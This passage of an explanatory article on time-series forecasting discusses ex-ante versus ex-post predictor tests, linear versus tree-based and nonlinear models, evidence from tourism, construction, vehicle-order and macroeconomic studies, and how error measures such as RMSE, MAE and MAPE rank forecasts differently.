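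Another assumption is that the model multiplies $\hat{x}$ by the full $\beta$, as it does if the owner trains it on actual temperatures and then gives it forecasts. If a forecast equals the true value plus unrelated noise of variance 1.25, the best coefficient for it is $2/(1 + 1.25) = 0.89$, and the squared error is 6.2 instead of 9. The owner can estimate this smaller coefficient by training the model on archived temperature forecasts instead of actual temperatures. Ridge regression also shrinks the coefficient, and a reduction from 2 to 1.8 would lower the squared error to 8.1. But a penalty tuned on actual temperatures will usually be too weak.

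### What the sales history already contains

Ashley's condition also assumes that the alternative to using $x$ is to forecast the average. An ARIMA model does better than that if $x$ is persistent, because high sales last month suggest that $x$ was high and probably still is. Suppose each month's $x$ is 0.7 times the previous value plus new noise, and its variance is still 1. We can then work out the expected squared error of three forecasts, assuming that all the coefficients are known:

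| Months ahead | ARIMA on sales alone | With $x$ forecast from its own past | With the actual future $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.86 | 6.04 | 4 |
| 2 | 7.44 | 7.04 | 4 |
| 3 | 7.73 | 7.53 | 4 |

An ex-post test, which uses the predictor's actual future values, would show that the predictor cuts the squared error by 42% one month ahead. In practice the owner would get a cut of 12%, falling to under 3% by the third month. The ex-post error doesn't grow with the horizon, so the test overstates the benefit most for the longest forecasts.

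An ex-post test understates the forecast error of every model that uses $x$, including ARIMA with exogenous predictors, random forests and lasso, but not that of plain ARIMA. It can also misrank the models that use $x$, because the error it omits, $\beta^2\,\text{Var}(e)$, is largest for the models that give $x$ the most weight.

The owner can avoid forecasting $x$ by using only its past values as predictors. In this example, a regression of next month's sales on this month's $x$ has a coefficient of $2 \times 0.7 = 1.4$. Its error is 6.04, the same as that of a model that forecasts $x$ first, because the coefficient already includes the forecast of $x$. A weather service's forecast can still be better, because it uses information that past temperatures don't contain.

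### Which models suffer more from noisy predictors?

In a linear model, an error of a given size in a predictor shifts the forecast by the same amount whatever the predictors' values. If the coefficient on temperature is 3 crates per degree, a temperature forecast that is 2 degrees too high raises the sales forecast by 6 crates in any month.

In a tree, the effect of an error in a predictor's forecast depends on whether the error crosses a split. For the shop whose sales rise by 6 crates for each degree above 20, a tree with a single split at 20 would add nothing at a forecast of 19 degrees and 30 crates at 21. An error of 2 degrees across the split therefore moves the sales forecast by 30 crates, although a forest would soften the jump by averaging trees with different splits. An error that crosses no split changes nothing. Because trees can't forecast beyond the range of past sales, they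 are safer than the straight line if the owner types in 45 degrees by mistake.

Noise in the temperature forecast also reduces the benefit of modelling the bend. Suppose the forecast is 20 degrees, and the real temperature is equally likely to be 15 or 25. Sales would then be 0 or 30 crates above their cold-weather level, 15 on average. A model with the exact bend predicts 0 at 20 degrees, while the best straight line for this shop predicts 15, which matches the average.

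This table compares the bend with the straight line over all months, with temperatures spread evenly from 10 to 30 degrees. Each temperature forecast is too high or too low by a fixed amount with equal chance, and the squared errors leave out the other noise in sales:

| Error in the temperature forecast | True bend | Best straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 degrees | 0 | 75 |
| 1 degree | 18 | 84 |
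| 2 degrees | 70 | 111 |
| 3 degrees | 154 | 156 |
| 4 degrees | 269 | 219 |

When temperature forecasts miss by 3 degrees, the straight line does about as well as the true relation, and when they miss by more, it does better. The true relation is steeper in the hot months, where it multiplies the temperature error by 6 instead of 3. A nonlinear model that wins an ex-post test can therefore lose to a linear one in practice, even if it has found the true relation. Training on archived temperature forecasts would help too, because the model would learn the curve as blurred by forecast error, which is the one it needs.

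### The tourism forecasting competition

Tourism researchers have argued for decades about whether economic predictors, such as incomes, prices and exchange rates, improve forecasts of visitor numbers. *The tourism forecasting competition* (Athanasopoulos, Hyndman and colleagues, 2011) is the largest test, with 366 monthly, 427 quarterly and 518 yearly series from tourism bodies and earlier studies. It compared pure time-series methods, such as ARIMA and exponential smoothing, with *econometric* models, which use explanatory variables. The pure time-series methods were more accurate. On the yearly series, even the naive forecast was hard to beat.

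Forecasting tourism with an econometric model requires forecasting the economy first. Athanasopoulos, Song and Sun (2017) call this a major challenge in *Bagging in Tourism Demand Modeling and Forecasting*, so they used only past values of the economic variables to forecast quarterly arrivals in Australia from six countries.

This solved one problem but left two others. The first was that the models started with many highly correlated lagged predictors, so small changes in the data could change which ones were selected. To reduce this instability, the study used *bagging*, which repeats the selection on many resamples of the data and averages the forecasts, much as a random forest does with trees. Bagging improved accuracy in almost all settings up to the third quarter of 2008. The second problem was that a predictor's effect can change, and then knowing its value doesn't help. After the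 Lehman Brothers bankruptcy in September 2008, bagging no longer improved accuracy and the usual economic variables stopped being reliable predictors.

The 2011 competition is hard to read as a general verdict against predictors, partly because nobody outside the project can check the result. According to freerangestats.info's *Tourism competition data* (2016), the organisers received the explanatory variables under restrictive conditions and couldn't release them. The post introduces a software package containing only the 1,311 tourism series, so its rerun on the quarterly series could only compare methods without predictors. The Theta method had the lowest MASE from four quarters ahead onwards, and the average of ARIMA and exponential smoothing beat either alone. The competition's result therefore doesn't mean that ARIMA was the best choice.

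The competition's models with predictors were traditional econometric ones, including dynamic regressions, vector autoregressions (which forecast several series jointly from each other's lags) and models whose coefficients drift over time. The results therefore provide little evidence about how a random forest or lasso would perform with the same variables.

However, other studies, including several that Athanasopoulos, Song and Sun themselves cite, found that econometric models beat time-series methods. In *Evaluating the forecasting performance of econometric models of air passenger traffic flows*, Fildes, Wei and Ismael (2011) found that models pooled across routes and including a world-trade variable beat univariate methods, sometimes by a substantial margin, depending on the error measure. They also found that human judgement improved on automatic model building.

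Some of this disagreement may come from the habit of testing models ex post, with the actual future values of their predictors. Fildes and colleagues included the univariate methods and a vector autoregression to provide unconditional forecasts, which don't assume that any future predictor values are known. Their winning models use world trade as an input, so if they received its actual future values, part of their lead would vanish in real use. The lead may also come from pooling the routes.

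### Quarterly construction prices

Two recent studies of low-frequency data ran the same models with and without predictors. Lyu and colleagues did so for their 78-quarter series of construction material prices. The predictors came from 145 producer price indices, which measure what manufacturers charge, and from economic indicators such as wages, housing starts and the oil price. The whole pool had over 200 variables, about the size of the panels that macroeconomists use. The study tested one-quarter-ahead forecasts on the last ten quarters, and the median MAPE across the wood, plastics and composites categories was:

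| Model | Without predictors | With predictors |
|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 16.7% | 6.5% |
| Recurrent neural network | 7.9% | 1.6% |
| Small transformer network | 17.6% | 6.3% |
| Vector error correction model | 20.6% | 25.5% |

Of the four models, only the vector error correction model, a linear model of several drifting series that tend to move together, got worse with predictors. The study didn't include tree ensembles.

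It isn't clear whether the study's forecasts used actual future values of the predictors. The study built its lagged columns only from past data, which rules out the crudest leaks. But its ARIMA equation relates each quarter's price to the same quarter's predictors, so a forecast for the next quarter needs that quarter's producer prices, and the paper doesn't explain where they came from. It also leaves release dates and data vintages to be dealt with when the system is put into use. This uncertainty matters a lot here because producer and construction prices for wood are nearly the same thing, and the study found strong correlations between them within the same quarter.

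The improvement may also be large because the baseline ARIMA model was poor. It had the same fixed orders for every material and used only the latest 32 quarters. Across all materials, the median price index rose by about 2% a quarter between early 2022 and early 2025, so a naive forecast would probably have missed by much less than 16.7%. The main results don't include a naive forecast to check this.

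### Monthly vehicle orders

Andersson and Persson (2025) took more care to exclude future information in their master's thesis, *Time-Series Forecasting for Industrial Demand*. They forecast monthly orders at a manufacturer of commercial vehicles, up to 12 months ahead. The 35 series covered Germany, Spain and a group of 30 European countries, split by product and power supply, with about 120 months each. The predictors were GDP growth and the company's own forecast of total vehicle registrations in each market. The test was ex ante, because they reconstructed which predictor forecasts had been available at each forecast date and gave the models only those.

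They fitted ARIMA to each series separately, with automatically chosen orders. The two kinds of boosted trees, LightGBM and XGBoost, learned from all 35 series together. These are the average errors for 2024:

| Model | RMSE without predictors | RMSE with | sMAPE without | sMAPE with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 367 | 331 | 88% | 97% |
| LightGBM | 362 | 308 | 92% | 93% |
| XGBoost | 360 | 375 | 99% | 101% |

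Adding the predictors lowered RMSE by 10% for ARIMA and 15% for LightGBM, but raised it by 4% for XGBoost. It did not improve sMAPE for any of the three models. Andersson and Persson conclude that predictors generally improve accuracy, but this depends on the error measure.

The results for individual series explain the difference. The average RMSE is the square root of the average squared error, so large series dominate it. Three overlapping European series account for about 94% of the squared error of ARIMA without predictors. On the European total, the predictors lowered ARIMA's RMSE from 1,241 to 1,073 and LightGBM's from 1,242 to 998. On the German total, RMSE fell only from 180 to 178 for ARIMA and from 155 to 154 for LightGBM. The average sMAPE gives every series equal weight, including those with almost no orders. In one German product group, adding the predictors raised ARIMA's sMAPE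 from 130% to 180% but left its RMSE at 2 vehicles.

Over the first three months, exponential smoothing without predictors had the lowest RMSE, at 284, compared with 305 for ARIMA and 309 for LightGBM with predictors. For months 10 to 12 the order reversed, with 308 for LightGBM, 380 for ARIMA and 461 for exponential smoothing. In the earlier example, a predictor became less useful at longer horizons because it was forecast only from its own past. The company's market forecast covers the full current and following year, which may be why it was still useful a year ahead.

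The thesis doesn't show which model family handles noisy predictors better. LightGBM improved the most and XGBoost got worse, although both are boosted trees trained on the same data, so differences in fitting and tuning seem to matter as much as the family. Because the trees learned from 35 series while each ARIMA model learned from one, LightGBM's lead over ARIMA may come as much from pooling the series as from using trees. A shop with a single sales series would still have the predictors' forecast errors but no other series to learn from.

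## Many predictors and nonlinear relations in macroeconomic forecasting

The forecasts of vehicle orders used only two predictors. An economist who forecasts inflation or unemployment can choose from more than a hundred, such as wages, orders, interest rates and house prices, and many of the records go back to about 1960. These series are monthly or quarterly, like the drinks shop's, but they have several hundred observations. Economists also have reason to expect nonlinear relations, because the economy seems to behave differently in recessions. Among low-frequency series, machine learning should therefore have its best chance with these.

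### What to do with a hundred predictors

Many studies of the US economy use FRED-MD, a monthly dataset published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis. *How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?* (Goulet Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues, 2020) uses a version with 134 series from January 1960 to December 2017.

Suppose that at the end of 1979 an economist adds the latest value of every series to an autoregression for unemployment. The economist has 240 months of data to estimate about 134 coefficients, and by the earlier formula for random predictors, estimation alone would more than double the expected squared error. With two lags of every series, the coefficients would outnumber the months and least squares would have no unique solution. With 134 predictors, there are also too many subsets to compare them all by AICc.

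Penalised regression can use all the predictors because the penalty limits how far the coefficients can move. The traditional alternative in economics is a *factor model*, which replaces the predictors with a few weighted averages of them, called factors. The usual method for computing factors, principal component analysis, picks the averages that reproduce as much of the joint variation of all the series as possible. The forecast then comes from an ordinary regression on a few lags of the target and a few factors:

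$$y_{t+h} = c + \sum_j \rho_j\, y_{t-j} + \sum_k \beta_k F_{k,t} + e_{t+h}$$

Here $F_{k,t}$ is the value of factor $k$ in month $t$. Because most economic series rise and fall together over the business cycle, a few factors can contain much of the information in the full dataset.

Averaging predictors tends to work better than selecting a few when many of them carry useful information, and worse when only a few do. Suppose inflation depends on the strength of demand, which is not directly observed and has a variance of 1. Each of 100 predictors equals demand plus independent noise, also with a variance of 1. The average of $k$ predictors then leaves $1/(k+1)$ of the variance of demand unexplained, which is 25% for three predictors and about 1% for all 100. A lasso that keeps three predictors and drops the others as near-duplicates loses useful information that ridge and factor models keep.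 But if only the oil price mattered, averaging it with 99 irrelevant series would mostly add noise, and lasso would do better.

A random forest does not estimate a coefficient for each predictor, and because it considers a random subset of columns at each split, different trees use different members of a group of similar predictors. This only partly protects it from the problems of having many predictors, because with 134 columns and 240 rows some irrelevant columns will be chosen for splits by chance. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues gave their forests the factors instead of the raw predictors, which also made the comparison with the linear factor model cleaner.

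### Autoregressions against early nonlinear models

Before large sets of predictors became common, economists tested whether nonlinear models could make better use of a series' own past than linear ones. In *A Comparison of Linear and Nonlinear Univariate Models* (1999), Stock and Watson forecast 215 monthly US series one, six and twelve months ahead. Most of the series started in 1959, and the scored forecasts ran from 1973 to 1996. They re-estimated the models every month, using only each series' past values as predictors.

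One of the two nonlinear models was the smooth transition autoregression, which moves gradually between two autoregressions as some variable, such as the change in the series over the past six months, crosses a threshold. It should suit an economy that behaves differently in booms and slumps. The other nonlinear model was a small neural network that always included a linear part.

The benchmark was an autoregression with four lags. The table gives the ratio of each method's mean squared error to the benchmark's, averaged over the 215 series. A ratio below 1 means the method was more accurate than the benchmark. The last column gives the ratio that each method exceeded on its worst 2% of series.

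| Method | 1 month | 6 months | 12 months | Worst 2%, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression, differenced if a test called for it | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.66 |
| Neural network, same test | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 2.31 |
| Smooth transition, same test | 1.03 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.99 |
| No change | 1.76 | 2.14 | 1.83 | 9.18 |
| Average of all 49 methods | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 1.32 |

The autoregression's number of lags was set by an information criterion. The neural network was slightly more accurate one month ahead and less accurate at longer horizons, and its worst forecasts were much worse than the autoregression's. Stock and Watson replaced any forecast of a change larger than all past changes with a no-change forecast, to imitate a person who would notice an absurd number. Without this correction, autoregressions were the best individual method at every horizon, because the nonlinear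 models occasionally made errors ten times their usual size. The average of all the methods' forecasts was more accurate than any single method's.

The "no change" forecast has a high average error because it did very badly on a few series. On the typical series, its squared error one month ahead was only 12% higher than the benchmark's.

### Four possible sources of a machine-learning advantage

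A random forest may beat an autoregression because of its nonlinearity, its extra predictors or its tuning. To separate these causes, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues fitted dozens of models that differed in one feature at a time and measured how each feature changed the *out-of-sample R²*, the share of the target's variation that the forecasts explain. They forecast industrial production, the unemployment rate, consumer prices, housing starts and the *term spread*, the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. The test covered 456 months from 1980 to 2017, with a growing training set and a separate model for each horizon.

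Nonlinearity helped most, raising the R² by up to 23 percentage points. On average, different penalties did not improve on the linear factor model, and methods that dropped predictors could lower the R² by up to 20 points. We would expect this pattern if the useful information is spread over many series, as in the demand example.

The tuning method mattered much less. The researchers compared an information criterion with two kinds of hold-out test. For linear models, ordinary cross-validation, which holds out each fifth of the data in turn, did about as well as the criterion. Holding out the latest 25% of the data lowered the R² by about 1.4 points. It also did badly in recessions for several series, perhaps because the held-out data often contained only an expansion.

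The fourth feature was the loss function. *Support vector regression* ignores errors below a set size and penalises larger ones in proportion to their size, not their square. Using this loss instead of squared error usually made forecasts worse. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues attribute the good results others had reported for the method mostly to its nonlinear version.

### One month ahead

These are the root mean squared errors of four models one month ahead, divided by those of an autoregression whose lag length an information criterion chose:

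| Target | Linear factor model | Lasso on all predictors | Random forest on factors | Kernel ridge on own lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Unemployment | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Term spread | 0.95 | 1.09 | 1.01 | 1.14 |
| Inflation | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Housing starts | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

*Kernel ridge regression* is a nonlinear method that compares the present month with every past month. Its forecast is

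$$\hat{y} = \sum_i a_i \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i - x\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $x$ holds the latest inputs, $x_i$ holds those of past month $i$, and $\sigma$ sets how similar two months must be to count. A ridge penalty keeps the weights $a_i$ small. In the last column the inputs are only past values of the target, so this model is available to someone with a single series.

The linear factor model beat the autoregression on all five targets, by 3% to 6%. The random forest was slightly worse than the linear factor model on average, with an error ratio to the autoregression of 0.965 against 0.954. At this horizon, most of the gain therefore came from adding predictors, and a linear model was enough to achieve it.

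The penalty can harm forecasts of the term spread. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues forecast the spread's level, but growth or changes for the other four targets. Interest-rate spreads are persistent, so next month's value is usually close to this month's. Lasso and kernel ridge both shrink the forecast towards an average, and their errors were 9% and 14% higher than the autoregression's. Adding the factors to kernel ridge raised its error to 38% above the autoregression's. The cause is probably the weakened persistence described earlier for ridge regression on levels, although the experiment did not test this.

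At three months, the random forest moved ahead, with an average ratio of 0.93 compared with 0.96 for the linear factor model and 1.01 for lasso. It was still less accurate than the linear factor model on industrial production (1.02 against 0.99) and about equal to it on unemployment.

### A year ahead

Twelve months ahead, the random forest beat the linear factor model on every target:

| Target | Linear factor model | Lasso on all predictors | Random forest on factors | Kernel ridge on own lags |
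|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Unemployment | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Term spread | 0.93 | 1.11 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Inflation | 0.90 | 1.06 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Housing starts | 1.05 | 1.34 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

One reason may be the target, which for growing series is average growth over the whole horizon. Suppose monthly growth consists of a slow component with a variance of 1, which hardly changes over a year, and monthly noise with a variance of 4. The slow component makes up 20% of the variance of one month's growth. In a twelve-month average, the noise variance falls from 4 to 1/3, so the slow component makes up 75%. A model that predicts the slow component better can therefore reduce forecast error by a much larger proportion a year ahead than a month ahead.

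The forests also avoided two problems described earlier. They forecast growth or changes for the trending series, so it mattered less that trees cannot forecast values outside the range of their training data. They also forecast each horizon directly instead of feeding forecasts back into the trees.

The benchmark may have made the gain look larger. It forecast each horizon directly, and Marcellino and colleagues found on similar US data that recursive autoregressions usually did modestly better at long horizons. It also had no moving-average term, so it was not a full ARIMA model. The experiment used one final dataset instead of the vintages available at each forecast date, which favours models with many predictors over models that use only past values of the target.

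For someone with a single series, the most relevant forest is the one trained only on the target's own lags. Its average ratio at twelve months was 0.99, hardly better than an autoregression. Kernel ridge on the same lags averaged 0.92, which suggests that smoothness matters when there are few inputs, since a forest's forecast jumps at each split. All of these models trained on at least 240 months, so the result may not hold for 60.

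Goulet Coulombe and colleagues repeated the experiment on quarterly US data for economic growth, consumption, investment, income and inflation, and found similar results. The benefit of nonlinearity was smaller on monthly Canadian data.

### Recessions and uncertainty

A model can learn a threshold effect only if the data cover both sides of the threshold. Suppose lending conditions have no effect on industrial production until banks are under severe stress, and then reduce it sharply. If banks were under severe stress in ten of 240 months, a model has only ten observations for estimating the size of the effect. A five-year record may contain no such months, in which case a linear model and a random forest will both miss the effect.

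The test period contained five US recessions. The ratios below cover only forecasts for recession months and again use the autoregression as the benchmark:

| Target | Linear factor, 1 month | Forest, 1 month | Linear factor, 12 months | Forest, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Unemployment | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Term spread | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
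| Inflation | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| Housing starts | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

For unemployment one month ahead, the linear factor model's error was 31% lower than the autoregression's in recessions and 6% lower over the whole test. Past unemployment gives little warning of a downturn, but orders and financial prices give more. Because a linear model achieved this gain, a large improvement during recessions isn't by itself evidence of a nonlinear relation. The linear model also beat the random forest on four of the five targets one month ahead, and it was much more accurate on inflation a year ahead.

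Goulet Coulombe and colleagues found that nonlinear models gained more in some economic conditions. Among models with many predictors, a rise of one standard deviation in an index of economic uncertainty increased the R² advantage of nonlinear models by about 35 percentage points. A similar tightening of financial conditions added about 7 points, and a fall in house price growth added about 12. These measures describe the economy on the date of the forecast, so a forecaster could use them to decide how much weight to give a nonlinear model. The advantage was larger on average in expansions than in recessions, though.

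The case for nonlinearity is also not settled. *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* reports that shrinkage was essential for forecasting US unemployment from many predictors, but that nonlinearity improved accuracy only a little. It used neural networks and predicted the whole range of possible outcomes, including the worst ones. The unemployment results of Goulet Coulombe and colleagues are consistent with this at one month ahead, where the forest's ratio was 0.93 and the linear model's was 0.94. Their twelve-month results are not, though the difference could come from the kind of forecast as much as from the method.

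### Random forests and inflation

Inflation has attracted the most attention because economists had long struggled to beat simple forecasts of it. *Forecasting Inflation in a Data-Rich Environment* (Medeiros, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2021) used US data from 1960 to 2015 to compare models with hundreds of potential predictors against a random walk, an autoregression and a model in which inflation has a drifting trend. The models with many predictors were systematically more accurate than these benchmarks, and the random forest was the most accurate. Medeiros and colleagues attributed its success both to how it selects variables and to nonlinear relations between inflation and other series.

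Goulet Coulombe and colleagues found similar results in a separate experiment. For inflation, a random forest on factors had 6% lower error than the autoregression one month ahead, 9% lower at three months, 15% at nine and 13% at twelve. When the forest used only lags of inflation, the gains were 2%, 7%, 9% and 4%, so the extra predictors accounted for a good part of the improvement.

Naghi, O'Neill and Danielova Zaharieva (2024), in *The benefits of forecasting inflation with machine learning*, reproduced the main US results, then added more methods, data for Canada and the United Kingdom, and the months up to October 2022. In this wider test, other methods were competitive with the random forest and often more accurate. The forest's forecasts were disappointing during the pandemic and the high inflation of 2020 to 2022. Some gradient boosting methods did better, as did a model with *stochastic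 volatility*, which lets the typical size of shocks change over time.

One likely reason is that tree forecasts can't exceed the highest value in the training data, so a forest trained only on years with inflation below 4% can't forecast 8%. Even if the data include the 1970s, the forest will average those months with calmer ones unless the predictors clearly show that they resemble the month being forecast.

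A drifting-trend model can adapt more quickly. With constant shock sizes it is the same as the ARIMA(0,1,1) model described earlier, which moves its forecast a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from the previous forecast to the latest value. The best $\alpha$ depends on how large the trend's shocks are relative to the temporary noise:

$$\alpha = \frac{-q + \sqrt{q^2 + 4q}}{2}$$

where $q$ is the variance of the trend's shocks divided by that of the noise. If $q$ is 0.04, $\alpha$ is 0.18. If $q$ rises to 1, $\alpha$ is 0.62. With stochastic volatility, $q$ can rise when inflation starts to make large lasting moves, and the model then follows the new data much more closely. An ARIMA model with a fixed coefficient would keep reacting slowly until enough new months had changed its estimate.

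The inflation surge did not hurt random forests everywhere. Boaretto and Medeiros (2023) forecast Brazilian inflation both from its components and from the total, and found that a random forest had done remarkably well at intermediate and longer horizons since the start of the pandemic. Brazil had experienced high inflation more recently than Canada or the United Kingdom, which may have given the trees more relevant months to average. For the euro area, Lenza and colleagues (2025) found that a forest that predicts a range of outcomes was competitive with, but not clearly better than, linear models and the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters.

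Larger comparisons also found no single best method. *Machine learning methods for inflation forecasting in Brazil* tested 50 methods on a database of 501 series. Machine-learning methods often had lower squared errors than traditional models, and the best forecasts often included tree ensembles, combinations of forecasts, and the expectations of professional forecasters and bond markets. *Inflation in Croatia* compared ten models with four sets of inputs and split the results at March 2020. No model was consistently best, and tree-based methods did better than the others only under specific conditions.

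### Where the simple model stayed ahead

The exceptions share a few features, including a short horizon. In the Canadian study of unemployment and inflation described earlier, ARIMA forecast better than tree ensembles one month ahead but worse six months ahead. The US results show the same pattern between a linear factor model and a random forest, though both had the advantage of many predictors.

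Calm data also favours ARIMA. For Indian consumer prices, Das and Das (2024) found a random forest substantially more accurate than ARIMA only when the sample included the pandemic. On earlier data, ARIMA was hard to beat. In Canada and the United Kingdom, however, forests did poorly in 2020 to 2022. Results can differ in this way because a crisis can reveal nonlinear relations that a forest captures, but can also push the target outside the range of the training data. Which effect is larger depends on what earlier crises the training data contain.

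Predictors can also stop being useful. For housing starts, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues found that adding the large set of predictors reduced accuracy over the last 20 years of their test. A year ahead, over the full test, the linear factor model was 5% worse than the plain autoregression, and a lasso on all the predictors was 34% worse. Whether machine learning beat linear time-series models for housing starts therefore depended on the method, since the lasso did worse than the autoregression and a random forest on factors did better.

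## Why MAE, RMSE and MAPE can rank the models differently

The macroeconomic studies ranked their models by squared errors, and another measure might have changed some of the rankings. In the forecasts of vehicle orders, for example, adding predictors improved ARIMA's RMSE but worsened its sMAPE. Measures can disagree because they weight large misses and small values differently. Each measure is also lowest for a different forecast, even when two forecasters agree on the probability of every outcome.

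### The best single number for an uncertain month

In *Shortcomings of the MAPE*, an answer on a statistics forum, Kolassa uses the example of predicting the roll of a fair die with one number to show that the best prediction depends on the error measure.

Let $y$ be the outcome and $f$ the forecast. The expected squared error splits into two parts:

$$E[(y-f)^2] = \text{Var}(y) + (E[y]-f)^2$$

The forecast affects only the second part, which is zero when $f$ is the mean of the possible outcomes (3.5 for a die). RMSE is the square root of the average squared error, so the mean minimises it too.

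For absolute errors, consider raising the forecast slightly. The miss grows for every outcome below the forecast and shrinks by the same amount for every outcome above it, so the expected absolute error changes at the rate

$$P(y<f) - P(y>f)$$

The expected absolute error is smallest when the outcome is equally likely to fall on either side of the forecast, so the best forecast under MAE is the median. For a die roll, any number from 3 to 4 is equally good.

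MAPE divides each absolute error by the outcome $y$, which gives each outcome a weight of $1/y$, so the best forecast is the median of the reweighted outcomes. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) derives this from a general result on weighted errors. For a roll of a fair die, the weights of 1 and 2 are 1 and 0.5, which add up to more than half the total weight of 2.45, so the best forecast is 2. Its expected MAPE is 52%, compared with 71% for a forecast of 3.5, even though four of the six faces are higher than 2.

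Sales often have a skewed distribution, because a very good month can exceed a typical month by more than a very bad one falls short of it. A common model for this is the *lognormal* distribution, in which the logarithm of sales is normal, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Kolassa gives the best forecasts as

$$e^{\mu+\sigma^2/2} \text{ for RMSE}, \qquad e^{\mu} \text{ for MAE}, \qquad e^{\mu-\sigma^2} \text{ for MAPE}$$

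With a median of 100 crates and $\sigma = 0.5$, these are 113.3, 100 and 77.9 crates. Their expected errors are:

| Forecast | RMSE | MAE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113.3 | 60.4 | 44.7 | 50.5% |
| 100 | 61.8 | 43.4 | 43.4% |
| 77.9 | 70.0 | 47.5 | 38.3% |

Each of the three forecasts has the lowest error on a different measure, although all three come from the same beliefs about the month. The forecast with the lowest MAPE is too low 69% of the time.

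The gaps between the best forecasts shrink quickly as uncertainty falls. With $\sigma = 0.1$, when sales are typically within about 10% of the median, the best forecasts are 100.5 for RMSE, 100 for MAE and 99.0 for MAPE. The difference therefore matters mainly for products that are new or sell erratically.

Gneiting's simulation of a volatile daily asset price shows how much the ranking can depend on the error measure. One forecaster knew the process that generated the data and predicted the true mean for each day, while another predicted 0.05 every day. Over 100,000 days, the constant forecast had a higher mean squared error (7.61 against 5.07) but a slightly lower mean absolute error (0.96 against 0.97), and its percentage error was about 18 times smaller. A third forecaster, who knew the process and predicted the median, which suits absolute error, had a mean absolute error of 0.86, lower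 than either of the others.

### Four months, two models and two winners

The measures can also disagree because they weight the months differently. Suppose a product sells 50, 100, 200 and 400 crates in four test months. Model A misses by similar amounts every month. Model B is a tree that is accurate in the other months but can't reach the peak, because its training data contains no sales that high.

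| Actual sales | Model A's miss | Model B's miss |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15 (30%) | 2 (4%) |
| 100 | 12 (12%) | 4 (4%) |
| 200 | 12 (6%) | 8 (4%) |
| 400 | 12 (3%) | 32 (8%) |
| **RMSE** | 12.8 | 16.6 |
| **MAE** | 12.75 | 11.5 |
| **MAPE** | 12.75% | 5% |

Model A has the lower RMSE, and model B has the lower MAE and MAPE. The peak month accounts for 92% of B's total squared error, so B's RMSE depends almost entirely on that month. The peak month has little effect on MAPE, and the smallest month accounts for 59% of A's total percentage error.

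If B missed the peak by 40 crates instead of 32, its MAE would rise to 13.5 and A would win on MAE as well. B would still win on MAPE, with 5.5%. We can work out how badly B has to miss the peak before it loses on each measure:

| Measure | Model B loses if it misses the peak by more than |
|---|---|
| RMSE | 24 crates |
| MAE | 37 crates |
| MAPE | 156 crates |

Model B could forecast 250 crates for a month with sales of 400 and still have a lower MAPE than a model that forecast 388 or 412, if it was more accurate in other months. When a series is growing or strongly peaked, RMSE therefore penalises trees that can't forecast above their training data much more heavily than MAPE does. If the owner mainly needs to know how many extra staff to hire for the busiest month, RMSE gives the more useful ranking here, but if each month matters equally in percentage terms, MAPE does.

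### The loss a model minimises in training

ARIMA, penalised regression and random forests normally forecast the mean, because their training is based on squared errors. Boosting software usually lets users choose between squared, absolute and percentage errors.

The choice can change a forecast even if the trees are identical. Suppose a leaf contains five past months with sales of 80, 90, 100, 120 and 210 crates, the last of them during a street festival:

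| What the tree minimises | Forecast from this leaf |
|---|---|
| Squared errors | 120 |
| Squared errors of log sales | 112.7 |
| Absolute errors | 100 |
| Percentage errors | 90 |

The log version averages the logarithms of the five values and converts the result back to crates. Similarly, an ARIMA model of log sales forecasts the mean of the logarithm. If the noise is normal, converting that forecast back gives the median of sales, which is 100 in the lognormal example. Multiplying the median by $e^{\sigma^2/2}$, which is 1.133 here, gives the mean. Whether the forecaster makes this correction can affect a comparison between ARIMA and a forest trained on unlogged sales.

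Part of the difference in accuracy between model families can therefore come from the losses used to train them. Suppose an ARIMA model forecasts the correct mean in the lognormal example, and a boosted model trained on absolute errors forecasts the correct median. The boosted model's MAPE is 14% lower and its MAE is 3% lower, while its RMSE is 2% higher, even though it captures no nonlinear relation and has no better predictors. A paper that reported only MAPE could easily credit the improvement to machine learning.

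Hewamalage and colleagues criticise published papers that score every model by MAE but train their own model on absolute errors and its competitors on squared errors.

*Foundation or Formula?* provides a cleaner test with TimesFM-3, a pretrained forecasting model from Google. The model returns a range of possible outcomes for each month, and its standard forecast is the median. One of the simulated processes was *intermittent demand*, in which most months have no sales. An item sold in 30% of months, and the average sale was five units. The table shows the range of scores across series with 24 to 200 observations.

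| Forecast | MASE | RMSSE |
|---|---|---|
| ARIMA, automatic orders | 0.924–0.996 | 0.698–0.765 |
| TimesFM-3, median | 0.683–0.780 | 0.774–0.806 |
| TimesFM-3, mean | 0.915–1.002 | 0.694–0.760 |
| Zero every month | 0.668–0.718 | 0.785–0.825 |

The pretrained model seemed to beat ARIMA easily on MASE, which is based on absolute errors, but it lost on RMSSE, which is based on squared errors. When the study replaced the model's median forecast with an average of its predicted outcomes, the two models were about level on both measures, so the whole difference came from which single number the model reported. A forecast of zero for every month had the lowest MASE of all, because zero is the median when 70% of months have no sales, but stocking to that forecast would leave the shelves empty.

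### Does matching the loss to the measure matter?

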